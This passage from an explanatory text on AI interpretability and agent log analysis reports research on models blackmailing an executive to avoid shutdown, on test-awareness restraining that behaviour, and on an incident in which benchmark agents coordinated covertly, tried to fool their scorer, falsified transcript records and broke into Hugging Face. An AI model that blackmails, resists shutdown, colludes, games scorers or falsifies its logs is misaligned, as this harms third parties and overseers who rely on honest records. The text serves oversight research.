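Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved 25 to 75 percent of the time, and studied one correct and one incorrect solution to each. Sentences that stated a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence on the answer than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations.

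In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated that five base-16 digits make 20 binary digits, which wrongly counts a leading zero. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, continuations became steadily less likely to reach the correct answer, 19. At sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and the success rate jumped. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model has chosen the right calculation but has not yet done it.

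These results suggest that the plans a model writes in its reasoning often guide what it writes next. They don't show the same for an orchestrator's plan written thirty actions earlier. The method also takes a lot of computation. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, and testing every sentence in a solution of that length takes more than 14,000 continuations.

### Testing a stated motive

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used resampling to test a stated motive. In the scenario, taken from earlier research, a model that handles a company's e-mail learns that an executive will shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. The model sometimes blackmails him. Its reasoning may include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers collected 20 blackmail runs from each of four open-weight models and generated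 100 continuations for each sentence.

Removing a sentence once may not be enough, because the model can express the same idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared, and counted the attempts. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, sooner than any other category. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, which in the worker's case would be roughly the difference between 90 and 88 percent. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail were more important.

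Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are more rationalizations than causes, but they call this a null finding, not proof that self-preservation plays no part. The shutdown notice stays in the prompt whether or not the model writes about its survival, and the model may respond to it directly. Deleting the sentence therefore tests whether writing the motive down makes a difference. Testing the motive itself would require editing the notice. In the same way, if the worker behaves the same without the sentence "the cause is plain", the obviousness of the bug may still have influenced it, because the code is still in its context window.

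Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other options. Sentences written by people, by other models, or by the same model in other contexts changed the rate of blackmail very little. Sentences that the model produced at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The imported sentences often fit badly, and the models tended to ignore them or quickly override them. Experiments that rely on handwritten edits may therefore understate how much a chain of thought matters.

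### How an unmentioned influence works

Resampling can also trace an influence that the chain of thought never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a professor's wrong opinion as a hint. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each one, chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then pasted longer and longer portions of that text into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 answers at each point.

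As the researchers pasted in more of the text, the model gave the hinted answer more often, and the rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. The model also wrote "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, 30 percent less often when it had a hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider, so the text does lead to the answer but is biased toward it. A worker's log may therefore contain no single sentence where the worker abandoned its plan.

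Comparing many chains of thought can reveal a bias that no single one shows. Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview a job applicant, and varied only the name and e-mail address on the application. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such decisions. But between applications with stereotypical names for Black women and those with stereotypical names for white men, differences in which sentences appeared in the reasoning accounted for 77.5 percent of the name's average effect. The result was statistically significant for five of eight résumés. An operator could likewise compare reruns with and without the warning about slow tests to see which reasoning steps the warning makes more common.

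### Recomputing activations

A log records the model's tokens but not its activations. A model with 48 layers that each pass on 5,000 numbers computes at least 240,000 activations for every token.

The activations at any point in a run depend only on the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the tokens up to that point. The randomness in a run comes from the sampler, and the log already records its choices as tokens. An investigator who has the weights and the exact tokens can therefore run the recorded tokens through the model again, without sampling, and recompute the activations at the moment the worker decided to edit. They will match the originals apart from small rounding errors caused by batching and different hardware.

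No comparable procedure exists for people. Even with complete minutes from the grocery chain, nobody can recover what was happening in a director's brain when she voted for the first small-town shop.

In practice, few investigators can recompute a model's activations, because they need both the weights and the exact reasoning tokens. The company that runs a hosted model has the weights, but its customers do not, and they may not have the raw reasoning tokens either. A summary of the reasoning is not enough, because different tokens produce different activations. Investigators can get both the weights and the tokens for an open-weight model, provided that someone has saved the tokens.

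In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues used this access to examine attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. Some components concentrated their attention on a few earlier sentences, mostly ones that set out a plan, expressed uncertainty or checked a result. Sentences that received more attention tended to have more effect on later sentences in the resampling test, but the correlation was weak, at 0.22. Attention shows what information the model may be using, but a separate intervention is needed to establish whether that information affects what the model does.

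### Plans that the model does not write down

A model can also plan without writing the plan down. According to the commentary *J-Space* (2026), Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced such planning in poems by Claude 3.5 Haiku. A model writing a rhyming couplet does best to choose the final word early, so that the rest of the line can lead up to it.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested whether such plans affect the text. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a technique they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they computed

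*J*ℓ = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)]

where *h* stands for the activations, *t* is a position in the text and *t*′ is the same or a later position. This is the average effect that a small change at layer ℓ has on the model's final layer, over a thousand texts. From it they derived, for each word in the model's vocabulary, a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to write that word sooner or later. Comparing the activations with these directions gives a list of words that the model is disposed to write, including some that it never does.

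The researchers gave the model the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the next line, the lens showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." They then swapped the amounts of "fight" and "light" in the activations and left the rest unchanged. This time the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended the line with "light". The unwritten rhyme had therefore influenced the words before it.

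Another experiment bears more directly on whether a system follows a plan. The model was shown a series of choices between A and B, was told that the last choice had made it happy or sad, and had to answer with a single letter. Before it answered, the lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy result or "switch" after a sad one. When the researchers swapped these representations between the two cases, the model's choice reversed in both.

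To test how often such interventions work, the researchers used 50 prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, such as the number of legs of the animal that spins webs. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the activations changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across all the prompts, the expected new answer ranked first after the swap in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These experiments show that models can hold an unwritten intermediate result or a short plan that affects what they write. The swap failed in the remaining trials, so the lens does not capture everything the model uses.

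The lens also helps to test motives. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a version of the blackmail scenario. As the model read the e-mails, before it wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the representations that concerned a test or a fictional setting, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 percent to 3 percent. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. Suspicion of a test had evidently helped to restrain it. But the 180 runs used only six prompts, so the 7 percent blackmail rate could be quite different with other prompts. The researchers did not remove "survival" in the same way, so its appearance does not settle the question about self-preservation that *Thought Branches* left open.

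### Why activations do not yet identify the plan

In some of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, the model represented something without using it. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but when it only had to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. In another test, a model that Anthropic had trained to pursue a hidden aim, getting high scores from the systems that graded it in training, represented "reward" and "bias" even when asked to multiply 17 by 23. So if the lens shows "test" just before the worker's edit, that alone is weak evidence that the reproduction step influenced the decision.

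When a step appears in the lens, the worker may be avoiding it. When the researchers told models to ignore a concept while copying a sentence, the concept appeared in the lens less often than when they told them to think about it, but more often than when they didn't mention it at all. Most of the words in the lens are single tokens, so "test" could appear whether the worker meant to run a test before the edit, after it or not at all. The plan depends on whether and when the test is run.

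Some behavior depends on computation that the lens does not show. When asked to continue a passage with lines of roughly equal length, the model broke its lines in about the right places, so it must have tracked their length. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the representations of numbers had no effect on the line breaks. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked the model for the length directly. Gurnee and colleagues call such processing automatic. The lens might show equally little when a worker reproduces bugs from habit, without needing a plan.

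Even an intervention that changes the worker's action would not show where the intention came from. Suppose an operator weakens the representation of "test" in the worker's activations and the worker stops writing tests. The representation mattered, but the orchestrator's plan, a habit from training or a comment in the bug report could have produced it. To find out which, the operator would still need a counterfactual rerun, in which she deletes the plan from the history, recomputes the activations and checks whether "test" is still represented. The unwritten plans in these experiments also cover only a few words or a single choice, whereas the worker's plan has to last for dozens of actions.

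### How well people explain themselves

People also give mistaken reasons for what they do, even soon afterward. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, people in a store judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favored the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behavior with a plausible theory about what causes such behavior, much as an observer would.

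The hint tests have nearly the same design as the stocking study. In both, the researchers control an influence, show that it affects choices, and then check whether the explanation mentions it. It would be unfair to fault a model for its omissions as though people reliably did better. But the rates of omission are not comparable, because a hint about an exam answer and the position of a pair of stockings are very different influences.

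The timing of the explanation also differs. Nisbett and Wilson questioned people after they had chosen, so their answers resemble a worker's final report more than its chain of thought. The closest human equivalent of a chain of thought is thinking aloud while solving a problem. But a person thinking aloud can also think silently, whereas a model that needs many steps may have to write a result down to carry it forward.

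Nisbett and Wilson thought that people can report what they are thinking about, such as a plan or an intention, much better than what caused a choice. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar to the first ability in Sonnet 4.5. They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. When they replaced "soccer" with "rugby" in its activations, it named rugby, so its report depended on what it was representing at the time. That gives some reason to believe a worker that writes "I will edit the file now", but much less reason to believe its account of why.

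## Reading logs that are too long for people

A person can read one worker's forty-step transcript in about an hour. A company that runs thousands of agents for days ends up with a log that nobody can read in full, so it has to rely on samples, search programs and other models. In August 2026, two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published an investigation of such a log, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They studied how agents that OpenAI was testing came to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

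### A shared effort that no developer planned

In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a target program. The instructions allowed agents to use only one specified vulnerability, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. But perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the targets couldn't be exploited that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed that they could leave messages for other agents in a shared software repository.

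By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared discoveries, divided up work and searched for a way to fool the program that would score them. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to try to find out how that program worked.

The shared effort was an emergent strategy in Mintzberg's sense, but the agents soon began making plans within it. One agent acted as coordinator and, while it was active, sent about 10 percent of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work derived from its assignments. The agents broke the benchmark's instructions, but many of them carried out assignments from one another, so whether they followed their plan depends on whether "plan" means the benchmark's instructions or those assignments.

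### What the records held

Wijk and colleagues worked with a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. OpenAI had stored the two separately, so the investigators could use one to check the other. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that sent each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six others, it found only an agent that had probably sent the message, and for the remaining one it found neither an action nor a probable sender.

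From this, Wijk and colleagues concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps or ended early, they estimated that the transcripts recorded a little over 90 percent of the activity itself. With a sample of 100, the 95 percent Wilson intervals are about 95 to nearly 100 percent for the first figure and 86 to 97 percent for the second. The check also provides little evidence about what agents did away from the board. Some exchanged files through other services, though the investigators' scans suggest that this was a small part of the total.

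OpenAI had found an earlier set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. A similar tracing exercise showed that this set held only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. While the investigators had only these transcripts, they were unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was, mistook the coordinator's name for the name of a project phase, and did not know that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts.

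In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, agents had deliberately produced some false records of tool use. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, although OpenAI was not using a scorer that did so. All the false records the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognize. The investigators found no sign that an agent had altered earlier parts of its transcript, but they could not rule out this or subtler falsification. When an agent can influence its own log, an entry that matches the plan is weaker evidence that the agent took the planned action. A second record that the agent cannot access, such as the log of the service it contacted, would help confirm that it did.

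The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but not for individual actions, so the investigators could not easily tell which of two agents had acted first. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and spaced the entries in between evenly. If an agent saw 10:00 at entry 40 and 10:20 at entry 60, entry 50 would get the time 10:10. These estimates are inaccurate when one action takes much longer than the others. If the agent ran a test just after entry 40 that took 15 of those 20 minutes, entry 50 would have come at about 10:17.

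To check the method, Wijk and colleagues hid known times one by one and estimated them from the others. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, although the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so this test mainly covers stretches where times are easy to estimate. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

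The investigators could not rerun most of the agents. About 95 percent of them used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, and even OpenAI's researchers could no longer access it. Nobody could restore one of these agents, delete an assignment from its history and see whether it still joined the attack. Without that test, the log shows at most that actions matched assignments. There is some reason to doubt that assignments determined which agents joined. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined it.

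AI readers tagged the reasons given in the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven agents mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' records, and 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labor. The investigators did not have time to check these tags carefully, and even correct tags would show only the reasons the agents wrote down.

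### Sixty-five years of reading

OpenAI did not allow the investigators to publish exact lengths, but many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If each of the 1,300 transcripts had 2 million, the total would be 2.6 billion tokens, or about 1.95 billion words at three words for every four tokens. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 130,000 hours to read them, which is 65 working years of 2,000 hours. OpenAI allowed the investigators to use up to 400 million tokens a minute, so models could in principle have processed the same text once in less than seven minutes.

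Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises. They used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided for free, and had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. For each of 12 kinds of behavior, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, the model read every part of every transcript. It listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote a report. The reports came to well over a thousand pages, so the investigators could not check all of them closely either.

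The readers made mistakes. One left a lot of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were genuine. A model that sorted messages by topic could not reliably tell attempts to falsify transcripts from attempts to fool the scorer directly, so the investigators merged the two categories.

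Some results depended on how strictly a reader applied a definition. Under strict criteria, at least 20 percent of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Under looser criteria, which also included some other forms of tampering, the figure was about 50 percent. Compliance scores depend on definitions in the same way.

Wijk and colleagues think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also think the investigation would have been impossible in the time they had without AI readers.

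### Bias and deception by the readers

A consistent slant in the summaries would be harder to notice than the errors above, which came to light because someone eventually checked. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another AI agent review the case, it suggested that the first account might have overstated how serious the behavior was, since other agents on the board had approved it. Wijk and colleagues therefore warn that the summaries they relied on may have been too charitable to the agents, or may have made them look more capable and better coordinated than they were.

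The investigators also could not rule out that the AI readers had lied. About 5 percent of the agents in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that read the transcripts, so the model had already cooperated in activity that its own reasoning described as out of bounds. The transcripts were also full of agents helping one another, which might have encouraged the readers to do the same. The investigators saw no lying, but they were not confident they would have recognized it.

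Spot checks offer limited protection against either problem. The investigators mostly read passages that an AI reader had picked out. Checking these passages can show where the AI reader misdescribed them, but to find what it left out, people also have to read material that no AI reader has flagged.

### Why evaluators read logs despite these problems

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators have to read logs because the outcome of a task leaves out too much. A programming agent may have passed by copying the fix from the project's version history, or failed because its tools were broken or the grader was wrong.

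They illustrate this with the airline tasks of τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer and must follow a company policy. They collected runs of 13 models and began with tasks that almost no model solved. Two AI judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the logs to check the grader's verdicts, and the researchers then checked the tasks by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks, including ambiguous instructions and reference answers that contradicted the policy.

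The usual score for this benchmark is the share of tasks that an agent would solve in all five attempts. Removing the 25 flawed tasks of the 50 raised the average score from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. This implies that agents scored only about 1.6 percent on the flawed tasks, since (50 × 20.8 − 25 × 40.0)/25 = 1.6. Removing tasks that agents fail always raises the average, so the result depends on the researchers' judgment that flaws in the tasks, rather than in the agents, caused the failures.

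The logs also showed how well agents kept to the policy under pressure. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushed for something the policy did not allow. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy about four times as often. The overall scores do not show this difference, which would matter to an operator who relies on standing instructions.

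Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding what the analysis is for, making sure the log contains the information it needs, checking the labels against human judgment, and measuring how the labels relate to outcomes. The purpose determines which errors matter. An evaluator who wants to know whether agents ever delete a database can accept a reader that raises many false alarms, because people can check the cases it flags. If she wants to know how often agents skip a step, both false alarms and misses distort the answer. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also starts with the purpose, and adds that analysts must understand the full context of the evaluation, including what the agents knew about it.

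They also answer the objection that AI readers bring back the original problem, because someone now has to evaluate the reader. They argue that a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent reader, because looking for one behavior in a fixed stretch of text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. The Hugging Face investigation only partly supports this. Its search for falsified records was a narrow task of this kind and found 96 transcripts, but it missed several cases that the investigators already knew about, probably because the falsification often happened in background processes that were hard to follow.

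### How well models find the decisive step

Identifying which step caused a run to fail is harder. The Who&When collection of failed runs tests this by measuring how often a model picks the step labeled as the decisive mistake. Shah put the best accuracy on it at about 14 percent. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, cite original results of 25.5 percent on the algorithm-generated part of the collection and 8.8 percent on the part people built. The best published results on those parts have since reached about 52 and 28 percent.

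Naagarajan and Streif ask how much of such accuracy a rule could achieve without reading anything. They test rules that always name the first, middle or last step, and define a method's *positional lift* as

lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position-only rule

They applied this measure to Who&When and to SILENT-Bench, their own collection of failed customer-service runs based on τ-bench. All accuracies in the table are percentages.

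| Collection | Failed runs | Best position-only rule | Best method they tested | Best published method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SILENT-Bench, retail, Llama 8B | 110 | 96 (last) | 12 | – |
| SILENT-Bench, airline, Llama 8B | 34 | 88 (last) | 53 | – |
| SILENT-Bench, airline, Llama 70B | 39 | 67 (last) | 31 | – |
| SILENT-Bench, airline, Gemma | 27 | 41 (last) | 44 | – |
| SILENT-Bench, airline, Qwen | 47 | 15 (last) | 32 | – |
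| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 126 | 16 (first) | 30 | 52 |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 58 | 12 (last) | 17 | 28 |

Always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time in three groups of runs, all from SILENT-Bench. Canale and Soulis describe this as a result for existing benchmarks in general, but on Who&When the best rules that use only a step's position were right only 12 and 16 percent of the time. The strongest published methods clearly beat those rules, although the original result on the hand-crafted runs was worse than always naming the last step.

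Always naming the last step does so well on SILENT-Bench because of how Naagarajan and Streif labeled the runs. In most of the failures, the agent did nothing irreversible but stopped too early and passed the customer to a human, so no single step made success impossible. For these failures, they labeled the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. When they replayed 596 failures, only 66, or 11 percent, had a step after which the agent could no longer succeed. On such failures, always naming the last step was right about as often as guessing.

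A reader can also score low because its definition of the decisive step differs from the one used for the labels. One AI judge picked the labeled step in 41 percent of the airline runs by the small Llama model. That rose to 85 percent after the researchers told the judge that giving up counted as the decisive step.

Many runs have no single decisive mistake. In TRAIL, another collection of labeled runs, 81 percent of the runs contain more than one marked error, with an average of about four. The worker in the running example might have misread the bug report, skipped the reproduction test and then trusted a test that proved nothing. A researcher who labeled only the skipped reproduction test would mark a model wrong for naming the misreading. Naagarajan and Streif cite *Who&When Pro*, which extends the original benchmark to harder and longer runs, among other works for the view that asking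 for one labeled step is often a badly posed question.

Some researchers label the kind of failure instead. Cemri and colleagues do this in MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent systems. Naagarajan and Streif cite this work among studies in which many failures come from unclear specifications or poor coordination. A label such as "unclear assignment" can apply to an entire run, so a reader does not have to choose one step, but people still have to agree on what the label covers.

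Models seem to attribute failures more accurately when they have the full execution trace and a reproducible environment. According to Canale and Soulis, the benchmark *TraceElephant* shows this. The failed runs in their own benchmark averaged about 14,000 tokens. A transcript of 2 million tokens is about 140 times as long, and none of these results shows how well a model would find the decisive step in a transcript that long.

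### Deciding which runs to read

Models that can tell failed runs from successful ones can also help people choose what to read. Naagarajan and Streif tested this on 660 customer-service runs, of which 596 had failed. They scored each method by how often it ranked a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a language model that read the runs scored 0.43. The model called 99 percent of the runs failures, which would have looked accurate because 90 percent of them had failed. A run's success depended on the final state of the company's database, and a failed conversation could end as politely as a successful one.

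Counting the steps did better, at 0.72, because failed runs tended to be longer. The best single signal, at 0.79, came from the agent's activations. The researchers averaged the activations from successful runs, measured how far each step of a new run was from that average, and scored the run by its most unusual step. This method doesn't require examples of failed runs, but most users of hosted models can't use it because they lack access to the activations.

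Even this signal would produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs fail and that the operator accepts false alarms on 10 percent of the successful runs. The signal would flag about 32 of the failures and 95 successful runs, so only a quarter of the flagged runs would be failures. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs failed, that share would fall to about 6 percent. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such scores to decide which runs people read first, not to replace human reading.

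### Ways to check an AI reader

When people read a random sample of transcripts, an AI reader can't choose what they see. Random sampling works well for common behavior but easily misses rare behavior. In the Hugging Face investigation, about 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified records, and the investigators' first search for deception covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. A random sample of 10 would have included no transcripts with falsified records 48 percent of the time (0.93¹⁰), and a sample of 30 would have included none 11 percent of the time.

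Rule-based coding uses a program that looks for fixed patterns. It uses few resources and gives the same answer every time, and others can inspect and dispute the rules. Wijk and colleagues used it to sort about 93 percent of the 1.2 million entries on the message board by type, most of them fragments of files. It worked less well when agents worded things inconsistently. A search for messages that reported on the scorer's activity returned 351 entries, and the investigators expect most to be false matches. Rules therefore work best for behavior that leaves a standard trace, such as a worker editing a file before running any test.

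Researchers can also test a reader on cases where they already know the answer. Suppose it finds 15 of 20 transcripts that people have confirmed as falsified. If it finds the same share of the other falsified transcripts, and all 96 that it flags are correct, there are about 128 of them (96/0.75). It probably misses a larger share of these, though, because people tend to confirm the obvious cases first.

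A second reader helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two readers each miss 20 percent of the cases independently, both will miss only 4 percent, but two copies of one model may miss the same 20 percent. Kirgis and colleagues used judges from two companies, and later discovered that another research group had already found many of the same errors in the airline tasks. The readers in the Hugging Face investigation all came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, but OpenAI repeated part of the analysis and got different results. Of 15 sampled messages about the attack, the investigators' AI agent had traced three to the early set of transcripts, while OpenAI's more detailed search traced six.

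An operator can combine several of these checks. Suppose she has 10,000 transcripts from workers that repair bugs, and an AI reader flags 500 in which the worker edited the code without a genuine reproduction test. People read 100 of the flagged transcripts and find that 90 are correct. They also read 100 of the 9,500 that the reader did not flag and find two that it missed. The estimated total is

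500 × 0.90 + 9,500 × 0.02 = 640

so the reader found 450 of about 640 cases, or 70 percent. Had people checked only the flagged transcripts, they would have seen that the reader was right 90 percent of the time and learned nothing about the 190 or so cases that it missed.

That number is very uncertain because it is based on two transcripts out of 100. The 95 percent interval for the missed cases runs from about 50 to 670. If people read 1,000 unflagged transcripts and found 20 missed cases, the interval would narrow to between about 120 and 290. Reading that many would take one person half a year, at an hour per transcript. A transcript of 2 million tokens takes about 100 hours to read, so 100 of those would take one person five years. People therefore have to sample short passages from logs that long, and Wijk and colleagues found such passages hard to interpret without the surrounding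 text.
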